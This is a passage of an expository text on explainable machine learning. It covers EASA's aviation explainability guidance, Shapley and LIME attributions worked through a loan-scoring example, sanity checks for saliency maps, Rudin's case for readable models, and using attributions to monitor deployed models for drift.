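A loan officer can spend an afternoon on Anna's file, but a pilot may have only seconds to use an explanation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) includes timing in its definition of explainability in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning. Under this definition, people must receive understandable, reliable and relevant information on how a system produces its results, with the right level of detail and at the right time. The paper is guidance for companies that may seek approval for such systems, and EASA does not present it as final.

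EASA separates testing from explaining. It uses "learning assurance" to mean evidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model performs well enough on new data. Engineers, certifying authorities and accident investigators need explanations that detail the model's inner workings, while pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers need "operational explainability", information they can use while doing their jobs. EASA calls an explanation relevant if its recipient can use it to judge whether the system's decision is appropriate.

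Whether a system needs operational explanations depends on how much authority it has. An improved display of nearby aircraft needs none beyond what existing cockpit rules require. An assistant that proposes a diversion route needs them because the pilot must decide whether to follow it. EASA asks for none from a fully autonomous system because no user is present to read them.

When the crew needs an explanation depends on the situation. If a system is about to lower the landing gear, EASA wants the crew to know beforehand, because lowering it changes how the aircraft flies. In a time-critical situation, EASA sees no benefit in a real-time explanation and allows it to come later. The drawback is that a wrong decision may be hardest to undo at such moments. The crew must then rely on warnings that the system is operating in unsafe conditions and on what EASA calls latent explainability, meaning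 what they learned in training about how the system works. For later investigations, EASA asks developers to provide a way to record the system's inputs and outputs in sequence. A lender needs similar records, because if it keeps only Ben's score and not the credit file behind it, nobody can later find the extra missed payment.

An experimental assistant for the control tower at Alicante airport in Spain shows how designers might divide an explanation by time. The assistant proposes the order in which aircraft should use the single runway. Venditti, Minaskan and colleagues (2025), in *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for Designing Operational Explainability for Human-AI Teaming Interfaces*, began with a six-level scheme for military information, from a ten-second summary to details that take over an hour to absorb. After trying it with controllers, they settled on four levels:

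| What the controller sees | When | Time to absorb it |
|---|---|---|
| Overview of expected traffic | Before or during work | Under 5 seconds |
| The new order and the main reason for a change | During work | Under 10 seconds |
| The full data behind the change | During work, on request | Under 1 minute |
| A log of all changes in the session | Afterwards | 1 to 5 minutes |

The ten-second explanation mostly gives the time each aircraft should use the runway, which shows a controller why one aircraft comes before another. It doesn't show why the assistant's learned model predicts that time for an arriving aircraft, so a controller who suspects a wrong estimate must open the next level or rely on experience. Venditti and colleagues had tested only simple prototypes when they published, and a realistic trial was still to come. Their work shows that designers can fit an explanation into ten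 seconds, but not that it helps controllers make better decisions.

A short explanation can also be wrong. EASA gives detailed advice on how long operational explanations should be and when they should appear, but it devotes only one sentence to their validity, asking developers to ensure it without suggesting how. Ensuring validity is the hardest part of explaining a neural network, and a pilot with ten seconds cannot check the explanation.

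EASA has since moved towards binding rules. The AI Act leaves civil aviation largely to the sector's own law, and in November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications in response to the section of the Act that contains Articles 13 and 14. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had still not responded to them in September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to individual parts of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of the concept paper, open for comment until 12 August, which extends the paper to advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent.

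For a conference of aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) drew up questions that a regulator might put to a company before approving an AI system. Most concern evidence about performance: whether validation covers abnormal conditions, whether the data are representative, and how the company will detect drift after release. The questions about the human role cover explanations, alerts, override and training. In this part, the regulator should also ask whether the role expected of the human is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations.

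## Why the model decided as it did: attributing one decision to its inputs

Most tools that explain a single decision produce an attribution, a number for each input that shows how much it moved the output away from a reference value. To explain Anna's 62 points, an analyst compares her with one or more other applicants and divides the difference in score among her income, her missed payments and her years in the job.

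### Dividing a difference in score

The analyst first chooses a reference case, here the average applicant, who scores 93 points. Anna scores 62, a difference of −31 to explain. The analyst then replaces the average applicant's inputs with Anna's, one at a time. Lowering the income from 45 to 40 takes the score from 93 to 83, the second missed payment takes it to 68, and the shorter time in the job takes it to 62. The attributions are therefore −10 for income, −15 for the missed payment and −6 for time in the job.

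The order of the replacements makes no difference here, because in the loan formula each input adds or subtracts its own points whatever the others are. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give a shortcut for linear models like this one, which holds if the inputs are independent of each other:

$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$$

The attribution $\phi_i$ is the input's weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. For Anna's income, that is 2 × (40 − 45) = −10.

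These numbers explain why Anna scores 31 points less than the average applicant, but not why the lender refused her, because it refuses the average applicant too. To explain the refusal, the analyst has to compare Anna with somebody the lender approves, such as Clara, who earns 50,000 euros, has no missed payments and has spent six years in her job.

| Reference case | Its score | Income | Missed payments | Years in job | Total |
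|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant | 93 | −10 | −15 | −6 | −31 |
| Clara | 118 | −20 | −30 | −6 | −56 |
| Zero for every input | 0 | +80 | −30 | +12 | +62 |

The last row uses a reference in which every input is zero, a common default in software. Anna's income counts against her by 10 points in the first row and in her favour by 80 in the last. Both figures are correct, but a loan officer who sees only "income: +80" might conclude that Anna's income is unusually good, when it only compares well with having no income.

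### Shapley values

Order matters when the effect of one input depends on another. This happens even with the loan model if the analyst attributes the decision instead of the score, counting an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0. Clara has 18 points to spare. If the analyst swaps in Anna's income first, the score falls to 98 and the approval becomes a refusal, so the whole change is attributed to income. If the analyst swaps in the missed payments first, the score falls to 88 and the whole change is attributed to them. The shorter time in the job lowers the score by only six points and never turns an approval into a refusal.

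Shapley values settle this by averaging over all possible orders. They come from a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its players. Three inputs have six possible orders. Income produces the refusal in three of them and the missed payments do in the other three, so each gets −½ and time in the job gets 0. The refusal is attributed equally to both, even though the missed payments took more points off Anna's score than her income did.

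In general, the Shapley value of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

$N$ is the set of all $d$ inputs, and $S$ is a group of inputs the analyst has already revealed. $v(S)$ is the model's average output when the inputs in $S$ have Anna's values and the rest come from the reference. The bracketed term is the change in output when input $i$ joins the group. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$.

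Lundberg and Lee, who call their version SHAP, prove that among methods that explain an output as a sum of contributions, only Shapley values have three properties. The contributions add up exactly to the difference between the output and the reference value. An input that is missing from the case gets zero. If a developer changes a model so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its attribution cannot fall. Some sensible-looking methods lack this last property. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) describes an older method that follows a case down a decision tree and credits each question with the change in the expected output at that point. Because the method uses only the order of the questions in the tree, an input's attribution can shrink when a developer makes that input clearly more important.

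The proof concerns only how to divide the difference. The analyst still has to choose the reference and decide what it means for an input to be unknown.

An exact calculation also has to cover every combination of known and unknown inputs, and a model with $d$ inputs has $2^d$ of these. The loan model has 8, and a model with 20 inputs has about a million. Analysts therefore usually try a sample of the combinations and accept some error. Lundberg and colleagues found an exact method for decision trees that doesn't have to go through every combination. They estimate that sampling would have taken almost two days of processor time to give precise results for their data on kidney patients, which has 333 inputs.

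Fraud teams may need an explanation within milliseconds. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) trained a second model to predict the first model's Shapley values quickly. In the best-performing version, the second model and a slower, more careful calculation ranked the same input as most important about 90% of the time. An analyst relying on the second model would have looked first at a different input in the remaining 10% of cases.

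### Fitting a simple model around one case

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, fits a surrogate that has to match the model only near the case in question. The analyst makes many altered copies of Anna's application, runs the model on each, and gives more weight to the copies that are most like the original. The analyst then fits a short linear formula to the results, and its weights serve as the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for

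$$\arg\min_{g}\; L(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where $f$ is the original model, $g$ the simple one, $\pi_x$ the measure of closeness to the case $x$, $L$ the mismatch between $f$ and $g$ on nearby cases, and $\Omega$ a penalty for making $g$ complicated.

For the loan score, this method recovers the weights 2, −15 and 3 for everybody, because the formula is the same everywhere. For the decision, the result depends heavily on how much the copies differ from Anna, who is 38 points short of approval. If they differ only slightly, the model refuses all of them and the fitted weights are zero, as if no input mattered. If they differ more, the model approves some of them and the weights are no longer zero, but these weights describe people with much higher incomes or cleaner records than Anna's.

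Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that no linear formula will be faithful if the model is far from linear even close to the case. They suggest measuring how well the formula fits the copies and showing the user the result. LIME generates the copies at random, so a second run can give different weights. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook such sources of uncertainty. Lundberg and Lee show that LIME's procedure produces Shapley values if the copies are weighted in a particular way. LIME's own settings don't produce them, so the weights it gives the inputs need not add up to the difference in output.

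### Inputs that carry information about each other

Real inputs are rarely independent. Suppose the lender's files also record each applicant's postcode, which the formula does not use. Applicants from Anna's postcode earn 41,000 euros on average and otherwise resemble the average applicant.

An analyst can fill in the unknown inputs from the general pool of applicants, regardless of the known inputs. Revealing Anna's postcode then doesn't change the expected score, so the postcode's attribution is zero. Alternatively, the analyst can calculate the expected score from the known inputs. After learning the postcode, the analyst expects an income of 41,000 euros and a score of 85 instead of 93. If the postcode is revealed first, its attribution is −8 and income's is −2. If income is revealed first, its attribution is −10 and the postcode's is zero. Averaging over the two orders gives −4 for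 the postcode and −6 for income.

Filling in from the general pool is usually called "true to the model", and using the expected score is called "true to the data" (Mougan Navarro, 2025, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*). The two approaches give the same values only when the inputs are independent (Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*).

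An operator who wants to repair the formula needs the attribution of zero, because the formula has no postcode rule to remove. An auditor who suspects that people from some districts do worse may learn more from the −4. Confusing the two attributions can lead to a false accusation. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this kind of mistake when it fitted a linear surrogate to the COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in the surrogate, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. She argues that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race directly.

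Filling in values from the general pool can create applicants who could not exist. If the lender's model also used age, the analyst might combine an age of 20 with 30 years in the same job. The training data would contain no such applicants, so a neural network's score for them may be arbitrary, and that score would go into Anna's explanation.

### Attributions and causes

An attribution describes the model, but people easily mistake it for a description of the world. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate LIME with a model that predicts flu, in which sneezing and headache count towards the prediction. Sneezing is a good reason to suspect flu, but stopping it would not cure the patient. Similarly, the −15 for Anna's missed payments doesn't show that they make her more likely to default.

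An attribution may not even predict how Anna's actions will change her score, because one action can change several inputs. If she took a new job at 50,000 euros, her income would add 20 points, but her years in the job would drop to zero and subtract 12, so her score would rise only to 70. Sarpong and Commey note that attributions become causal only under assumptions about how the data came about, which people rarely state and which are true even less often.

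### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use attribution methods at work, 21 of whom had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One recalled a refused loan for which one explanation showed a bankruptcy counting towards the refusal and another showed it counting against.

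The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, which has seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings for some defendants, meaning that one method tended to rank low the inputs that the other ranked high. The methods disagreed more on German credit data, which has 20 inputs, and still more on news articles, where each word is an input.

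The methods disagree partly because they measure different things. The gradient method measures how fast the output changes as each input changes. For the loan model it returns the weights 2, −15 and 3, so it ranks missed payments first for every applicant. Another method multiplies the gradient by the input's value, which gives 80, −30 and 12 for Anna and ranks income first. Both describe the formula correctly. The results of Krishna and colleagues fit this account. The gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the input. Gradient times input consistently agreed with Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along the path from a reference case to the real one. Methods from one pair consistently disagreed with methods from the other.

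Sarpong and Commey therefore think it usually makes little sense to ask which of two methods is correct. They want researchers to choose assumptions that suit the task and report them, and they offer a ten-item checklist for doing so. This advice is good but doesn't solve the whole problem. Krishna and colleagues found at least as much disagreement for neural networks as for a simpler linear model. They suggest that complex models are harder to approximate, so different methods may make different errors. The lender can check any attribution of the loan score against the formula, but it can't do this with a neural network.

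Practitioners have no established way to choose when explanation methods disagree. In an online study by the same team, 86% of responses showed that people either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know what to do. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. The lender would then not have to choose, but methods that agree can still be wrong.

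### Saliency maps that barely depend on the model

In image recognition, the inputs are pixels, and software usually displays their attributions as a saliency map, a picture that highlights the important pixels. A map that highlights the outline of a bird looks like a convincing explanation of the label "bird".

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained image network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change a great deal. Maps from the plain gradient and from GradCAM, a method that uses the network's late layers, did change, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed almost the same.

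In a second test, the researchers trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised the training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as though the network had recognised it. The researchers compare such maps to the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that finds outlines without a learned model. An engineer who used these maps to debug a network would mostly see features of the image rather than what the network had learned.

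After several of the network's layers had been randomised, the bird was still visible in the Integrated Gradients map, but the signs of the attributions had become unrelated to the original ones. The method multiplies gradients by the pixel values, so the image appears in the map whatever the network does, and someone who judged the map only by eye would miss the change in signs.

Later work weakened the case for using the test to rank methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) combined several objects in one image and trained networks to label only one of them. Guided Backpropagation passed on these images, so its earlier failure depended partly on the choice of images. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) shows that maps made of random noise score very well, because noise is different every time. An operator can take a clear failure as a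 reason to distrust a method for that kind of task, but a pass gives little reassurance.

### Testing faithfulness

Researchers rarely know the true reasons for a complex model's output, so they test attributions indirectly. In a deletion test, they remove inputs in order of attributed importance, starting with the highest, and measure how quickly the output changes or the model's confidence falls. In an insertion test, they put the inputs back in the same order. If the attributions are faithful, the first few inputs should cause most of the change in both tests.

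A model usually needs a value for every input, so "removing" an input means replacing its value with another. If the analyst replaces Anna's values with average ones, one at a time, her score changes by 15 points for missed payments, 10 for income and 6 for time in the job. This matches the ranking of the attributions against the average applicant. If the analyst uses zero instead, the changes are 30, 80 and 12, and the same attributions fail the test, even though they are correct relative to the average applicant. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) describes an experiment in which the ranking of six attribution methods varied with the replacement value. Removal can also create inputs unlike anything in the training data, and then the analyst can't tell whether the output changed because information was removed or because the input was unfamiliar to the model. A survey, *Explainable artificial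 intelligence (XAI): from inherent explainability to large language models* (2025), describes a deliberately wrong attribution called Fake-CAM that beats leading methods on existing tests.

Recent evaluations find that attributions give some information about models, though often not much. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) evaluates SHAP and LIME on groups of models that predict about equally well. On California house prices, both methods failed the faithfulness test 6% of the time. On wine quality, where the inputs are 11 correlated chemical measurements, SHAP failed 26% of the time and LIME 20%. The paper also reports a rank correlation, on which random attributions score about 0 and a perfect ranking would score 1. SHAP scored 0.63 on the house data and 0.29 on the wine data, while LIME scored 0.71 and 0.31. Like the wine data, loan data have correlated inputs, because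 income, age and time in a job tend to rise together.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight versions of Shapley values on five datasets, including credit and fraud data. No version did best on every measure. The version that used zeros as its reference scored best on the deletion test, but its rankings had little in common with those from versions that used real cases. Versions that concentrated on a few inputs scored well on the insertion test but were less stable when a case changed slightly. Good scores on such tests also did not predict which explanations analysts found clear.

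A stricter test is to change the feature that supposedly matters and measure the effect on the output. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) does this for 116 features, which are patterns of activity inside a language model that researchers can strengthen or weaken. SHAP's estimates of how much each feature mattered had a correlation of about 0.26 with the measured effects. SHAP did no better than chance at identifying whether a feature pushed the output up or down, while the weights of a simple linear classifier reached 0.41 on that question. This is discouraging for control, because someone who plans to adjust a feature needs to know which way the output will move. But these features are inside a language model, and the same test on a credit model could turn out differently.

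### Rudin's case for readable models

A lender that kept the three-input formula would avoid all of these difficulties. Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should generally rest on readable models for this reason, and that explaining black boxes perpetuates bad practice. She writes that an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and that a user who can't tell which explanations are wrong can trust neither the explanation nor the model. An operator who suspects a fault must also troubleshoot two models, the original and the one that explains it.

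Exact Shapley values avoid this criticism once the analyst has fixed the reference, but Rudin's complaint about missing detail still applies. In one of her examples, a saliency map for the label "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as a map of the same photograph for the label "transverse flute". Each map shows which parts of the photograph the network uses but not how it uses them. Similarly, many formulas would give −10, −15 and −6 for Anna but differ considerably in their results for other applicants.

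Rudin also argues that complex and simple models often perform about equally well when the inputs are meaningful facts, such as income or past arrests. She therefore rejects the usual argument for black boxes, that they are more accurate. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms her team tried differed in accuracy by at most 1%. The team gained more from reading its models, which exposed errors in the data and false assumptions that it could then correct.

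Defenders of post-hoc explanation dispute both the accuracy claim and the idea that simple models are easier to understand correctly. On three medical datasets, Lundberg and colleagues found that models built from many decision trees predicted better than linear models. They also simulated a risk that depended only on age and body mass index. As they made the true relationship more curved, the linear model's poor fit led it to put weight on irrelevant inputs. Its weights were easy to read but misrepresented the risk. This is a fair warning about linear models, but it doesn't refute Rudin, who also recommends rule lists and other readable models that can fit curved relationships. The comparison did not include those.

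*Why Should I Trust You?* argues more practically that many of the best models are not readable, and that a method that works on any model lets developers compare all of them in the same way. An imperfect explanation can also be good enough for a particular job. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a program that sorted online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with either subject. The developers could confirm this by counting the word in the training data, so they didn't have to trust LIME. *Explainability* similarly defends partial explanations tailored to a task. It adds that judges can't say exactly how they weighed each fact either, and that readable models usually take more work to build. But it concedes to Rudin that if a simple surrogate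 matches a black box very closely, developers should ask why they aren't using the simple model instead.

Rudin allows that some high-stakes decision might require a complete black box, but says she has not yet found one in her work on health care, criminal justice, energy and finance. A lender can test whether its loan decisions require one by fitting the best readable model it can to the same records and comparing it with the network on later borrowers. If the readable model does as well, the lender has little reason to accept an opaque one. If the network is clearly better, post-hoc explanations may be the only ones available, and staff should check any fault these explanations suggest by changing the relevant input and running the network again.

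## Monitoring a deployed model through its explanations

A lender that can attribute one score to its inputs can do the same for every application, average the results each month and watch for changes. Counting the model's mistakes would be more direct, but a borrower may take years to default, and until then the lender doesn't know which approvals were wrong. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls the time between a decision and its outcome the blind period. It lasts days or weeks for card fraud, until customers report charges they didn't make, and can last months or years for medical predictions.

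In the meantime, operators watch proxies, which are quantities they can measure immediately and expect to change when the model gets worse. Attributions are one such proxy, and how useful they are depends on what has changed.

### Kinds of drift

Researchers describe drift in terms of the inputs $X$ and the outcome $Y$. In covariate drift, the mix of inputs, $P(X)$, changes, but people with the same inputs are as likely to repay as before. This might happen if the lender opened a branch in a university town, where applicants have lower incomes and have spent less time in their jobs. In concept drift, the relation between inputs and outcome, $P(Y|X)$, changes. If a well-paying local employer starts laying off staff, applicants with high incomes may default more often even though their files look the same as last year's. Some researchers add a third kind, a change in the overall rate of the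 outcome, $P(Y)$, which can happen only if $P(X)$ or $P(Y|X)$ also changes.

Drift also varies in speed. *DriftGuard* (Alam, Rahman and Sadeqa, 2026), a paper about forecasting shop sales, uses a common division of drift into four types. Sudden drift happens all at once. In gradual drift, old and new patterns are mixed for a while, and in incremental drift the pattern changes slowly. In recurring drift, an earlier pattern returns, as it does with the seasons.

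Faults in the data can look like covariate drift even when the applicants haven't changed. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues, 2022) mentions a data feed that switches from feet to inches, and a lender that trained a model that relied on age and then made age optional on its application form. The distinction matters because, as *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (Decker, Thon and colleagues, 2024) points out, retraining may be unavoidable after concept drift but won't fix a defective sensor.

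### Four signals in the loan model

The lender can monitor the model's inputs, its outputs, the attributions of its scores, and the attributions of its errors. Suppose the credit agency's feed breaks and reports 0 missed payments for every applicant. The average number of missed payments on file drops from 1 to 0, and the average score rises from 93 to 108, above the approval threshold of 100. Measured against the average applicant in the training data, the average attribution for missed payments rises by 15 points, while those for income and years in the job don't change. Monitoring inputs, outputs or score attributions would reveal this fault long before anyone defaults.

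An output monitor alone can't locate a fault. Falling wages and double-counted payments can lower the average score by the same amount, as they did Ben's score, but attributions show which one caused the drop. An output monitor can even miss a problem. If wages rose by 7,500 euros in the month the agency began double-counting payments, the average score would stay at 93.

An input monitor would also have separated these cases. In a formula this simple, an input's average attribution is its weight times the change in its average, so attributions only convert these changes to a common unit, points. This still lets the lender compare a change in income with a change in missed payments. Attributions are more useful for a neural network, where nobody can work out the effect of a change in income by hand.

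Input monitors also need a rule for deciding how much change is too much. Financial firms often use the population stability index, which sorts applicants into groups and compares the share in each group in training, $q_i$, with the share now, $p_i$:

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (p_i - q_i)\,\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Suppose half of the training applicants earned less than 45,000 euros. If 70% of current applicants earn less than that, the index is 0.17, and if 75% do, it is 0.27. By a common rule of thumb, anything above 0.2 is a significant shift, so only the larger change raises an alarm. Solozobov notes that this threshold has no theoretical grounding. The threshold is also the same whether or not the model uses the input.

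This can cause false alarms. If the lender advertises in a new district, the postcodes in its files will change and the input monitor will raise an alarm. But the loan formula doesn't use postcodes, so if the new applicants otherwise resemble the old ones, their scores won't change, and neither will attributions that are true to the model. Attributions that are true to the data might still change, because they can give an unused postcode some of the credit for income.

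Now suppose that income stops predicting repayment, but the applications look the same as before. David earns 60,000 euros and otherwise matches the average applicant, so he scores 123 points and gets a loan. His income contributes 30 points both before and after the change. To detect the problem, the lender has to attribute the model's mistakes, rather than its scores, to the input features.

With an average income, David would have scored 93, and the lender would have refused him. If he repays, his income turned a wrong refusal into a correct approval, so its attribution for the error is −1. If he defaults, his income turned a correct refusal into a wrong approval, so its attribution is +1. If 90 out of 100 borrowers like David repay, the average attribution is −0.8, so using income prevents far more mistakes than it causes. If only 50 repay, the average is 0, and using income no longer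 helps. The lender can calculate this average only after it knows who repaid, and only for people it lent to.

| What changes | Inputs | Average score | Attributions of the score | Attributions of the error, once outcomes are known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The feed records every missed payment as 0 | Missed payments fall | 93 to 108 | +15 for missed payments | Missed payments stop preventing mistakes |
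| Wages rise by €7,500 and the agency double-counts | Both rise | Stays at 93 | +15 for income, −15 for missed payments | May change for both |
| Applicants come from a new district | Postcodes change | No change | No change | No change |
| Income stops predicting repayment | No change | No change | No change | Income stops preventing mistakes |
| The feed attaches incomes to the wrong files | No change in any single input | No change | No change on average | Income stops preventing mistakes |

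No calculation based on the applications alone could detect that income had lost its predictive value. Imagine that the lender receives the same applications in two different years, but the high earners all repay in the first year and half of them default in the second. The model gives the same scores in both years. The attributions are also the same, because they depend only on the applications, the model and the reference case, so the lender can't use any of these to tell the two years apart. Incomes entered in the wrong files are slightly easier to detect, because a monitor that checks several inputs together might show that income no longer rises with years in the job.

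### Attributing a hospital model's errors

Lundberg and colleagues tested error attribution on a model that predicts how long a hospital procedure will take. Their data covered 147,000 procedures from 2012 to 2016, with 2,185 inputs for each. They trained the model on the first year and then ran it on the next three years as if the hospital were using it. For each procedure they calculated Shapley values for the model's error instead of its prediction, and they plotted each input's contribution over time. A rising line means the input is reducing the error less, or is adding to it.

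The researchers deliberately introduced one fault by swapping the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 two-thirds of the way through the data. The swap was not visible in the model's overall error, but the room 6 label's contribution to that error changed clearly when the labels were swapped. An input monitor could easily have missed the swap too, because the number of procedures recorded in each room would hardly have changed if the two rooms were about equally busy.

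They found two other problems that they had not planted. Soon after the simulated deployment began, the error attributed to general anaesthesia rose sharply for a short time. The researchers traced this to a temporary, previously unnoticed configuration problem in the hospital's electronic records that had affected some of the procedures. The second problem developed gradually. Knowing that a patient had atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, at first made the predictions more accurate, but it slowly became less useful and eventually made them worse, because new technology and staffing changes had altered how long treatment for the condition took.

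The two unplanted problems are better evidence than the room swap, since the researchers didn't know where to look for them. But the study used old records, and a hospital that monitored 2,185 inputs would need a way to decide which lines to investigate, because some would rise by chance. The setting also suits the method unusually well, because a hospital knows on the same day how long a procedure took. Its error attributions are therefore almost up to date, while a lender's error attributions would describe loans from months or years ago.

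### Amazon's alarm for changed rankings

Amazon's cloud service offers a monitor that doesn't have to wait for outcomes. It ranks a model's inputs by importance in the training data, ranks them again in current use, and compares the two rankings. As Nigenda and colleagues describe it, the comparison uses a measure called normalised discounted cumulative gain:

$$\text{NDCG} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m} a(f'_i)/\log_2(i+1)}{\sum_{i=1}^{m} a(f_i)/\log_2(i+1)}$$

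Here $f_i$ is the input that ranked $i$-th in training, $f'_i$ is the input that ranks $i$-th now, and $a$ is an input's importance in training. The top-ranked input counts fully, and each lower-ranked input counts less. The result is 1 if the order hasn't changed, and the monitor raises an alert if the result falls below 0.9.

Suppose the importances in training were 0.5 for income, 0.3 for missed payments and 0.2 for years in the job. The denominator is 0.5 + 0.3/1.58 + 0.2/2 = 0.789. If the order reverses, the numerator is 0.2 + 0.3/1.58 + 0.5/2 = 0.639, and the result is 0.81.

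| Order of importance in use | Result | Alert |
|---|---|---|
| Income, missed payments, years in job | 1.00 | no |
| Income, years in job, missed payments | 0.98 | no |
| Missed payments, income, years in job | 0.91 | no |
| Missed payments, years in job, income | 0.86 | yes |
| Years in job, income, missed payments | 0.84 | yes |
| Years in job, missed payments, income | 0.81 | yes |

With these importances, another input can replace income as the most important without raising an alert. The formula also uses only the importances from training, so a change of any size has no effect on the result if it preserves the order.

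The monitor can therefore miss the broken feed. Suppose the lender measures an input's importance by the average size of its attribution, ignoring sign, and that this was 20 points for income, 12 for missed payments and 8 for years in the job, the same proportions as 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. When the feed reports 0 missed payments for every applicant, each applicant gets +15 for that input. Its importance rises from 12 to 15, which still ranks second, so the result is 1.00. If the software instead measures attributions against current applicants, who all have 0 missed payments on file, the input's importance drops to 0 and it ranks third. The result is then 0.98, which still triggers no alert, although the average applicant now gets a loan.

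Amazon's service has a separate monitor for inputs, which should catch this fault. The ranking monitor would still be better if it also tracked each input's average signed attribution.

### Whether changed attributions mean worse predictions

Mougan Navarro compares the full set of attributions for each case, not just their ranking. He uses a second model to predict from these attributions whether the case comes from the training data or from current use. If it can, the explanations have changed, which he calls explanation shift. This method can reveal changes in how inputs combine. For example, missed payments might once have been more common among low earners and now be more common among high earners, even though the overall distribution of each input is the same.

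He reports that, on artificial and real data, explanation shift is more sensitive to changes in a model's behaviour than methods that compare the data directly. But behaviour can change without becoming worse. His thesis includes an artificial example in which the explanations shift and the predictions don't.

Decker and colleagues accept that attributions can be more informative than inputs, but they say it remains unclear when a change in attributions reliably signals a loss of performance. They also warn that raising an alarm whenever an important input drifts can be misleading if the model is robust to that drift. In the loan model, for example, if incomes rise by 10,000 euros among applicants who already have more than 140 points, each of them gains 20 points for income, so an attribution monitor registers a large change even though the lender would have approved all of them anyway.

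This warning is an argument, not a result of the researchers' experiments, which tested whether attributions identify the inputs that cause a loss of performance. The researchers trained small image-recognition networks on four sets of pictures, including handwritten digits and chest X-rays, then altered the pictures in eight ways, for instance with fog or with spatter on the lens. To measure the damage, they restored groups of pixels to their original values and recorded how far the error fell. They compared this with the change in the pixels' attributions. The correlation was below 0.1 in 24 of the 32 tests and never higher than 0.32. In most of these tests, an operator who used changes in attributions to decide which part of the picture to repair would have done little better than guessing.

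Their own method does better, with correlations between 0.25 and 0.82. It matches each new picture with the most similar one from the training data and assumes that both have the same correct label. It then uses Shapley values to calculate how much each changed pixel adds to the estimated error. This needs no new outcomes, but it depends on the assumption about labels, which is reasonable for dirt on a lens because a dirty picture of a 4 still shows a 4. The assumption fails if income stops predicting repayment, because the method would give David the outcome of a similar borrower from before the change.

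Mougan Navarro shows that attributions can detect a change in how a model behaves, and Decker and colleagues show that a changed attribution may not identify the cause of an error. These results are compatible, and neither implies that unchanged attributions are a sign that a model is working well.

Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, give counterexamples to the idea that a model's most important inputs change when its performance does. They trained two kinds of tree-based model on several datasets, added random noise to the test cases, and checked whether the inputs with the largest average Shapley values changed. They measured performance on a scale where guessing scores 50% and perfect ranking scores 100%. On artificial data, one model fell from 94.7% to 84.6%, but its top five inputs kept the same order. On household-spending data, a different kind of noise lowered performance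 only from 87.0% to 86.6%, yet just one of the top three inputs kept its place.

Rankings can miss such damage. If the loan model's feed attaches incomes to the wrong applicants' files, individual applicants get the wrong scores, but the average size of income's attribution doesn't change. Noise can have a similar effect, because it can make an input less accurate without reducing how much the model relies on it.

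The averages can also hide harm to particular groups. Zafar and colleagues added noise to age and race in the COMPAS data on defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, strong noise raised the share whom the model wrongly flagged from 38% to 70% in the protected group and from 10% to 36% in the other group. Age was not among the five most important inputs before or after the noise was added, so someone who checked only those five would not have seen that age had changed. The researchers found the harm by counting errors in each group, which requires data on outcomes.

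They recommend combining several monitors and raising an alert if any of them detects a change. Their combination raised an alert in all 22 tests, including one in which the model performed exactly as well as before. They acknowledge that they still need to study false alarms. The results show that rankings can miss serious damage, but they don't yet show that the combined system would be practical.

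Operators can also reserve attributions for diagnosing problems that other monitors have detected. The system that Alam and colleagues propose for shop sales signals drift when at least three of its four detectors agree, then uses Shapley values to help find the cause. Three of the detectors use the gap between forecast and actual sales, so at least two of those behind any alarm need actual sales figures, which shops have within days. Alam and colleagues report that the system found about 98% of the drifts they had inserted into real sales data. A lender could also use attributions only for diagnosis, but its alarms would have to rely much more on proxies.

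### What proxies can establish during the blind period

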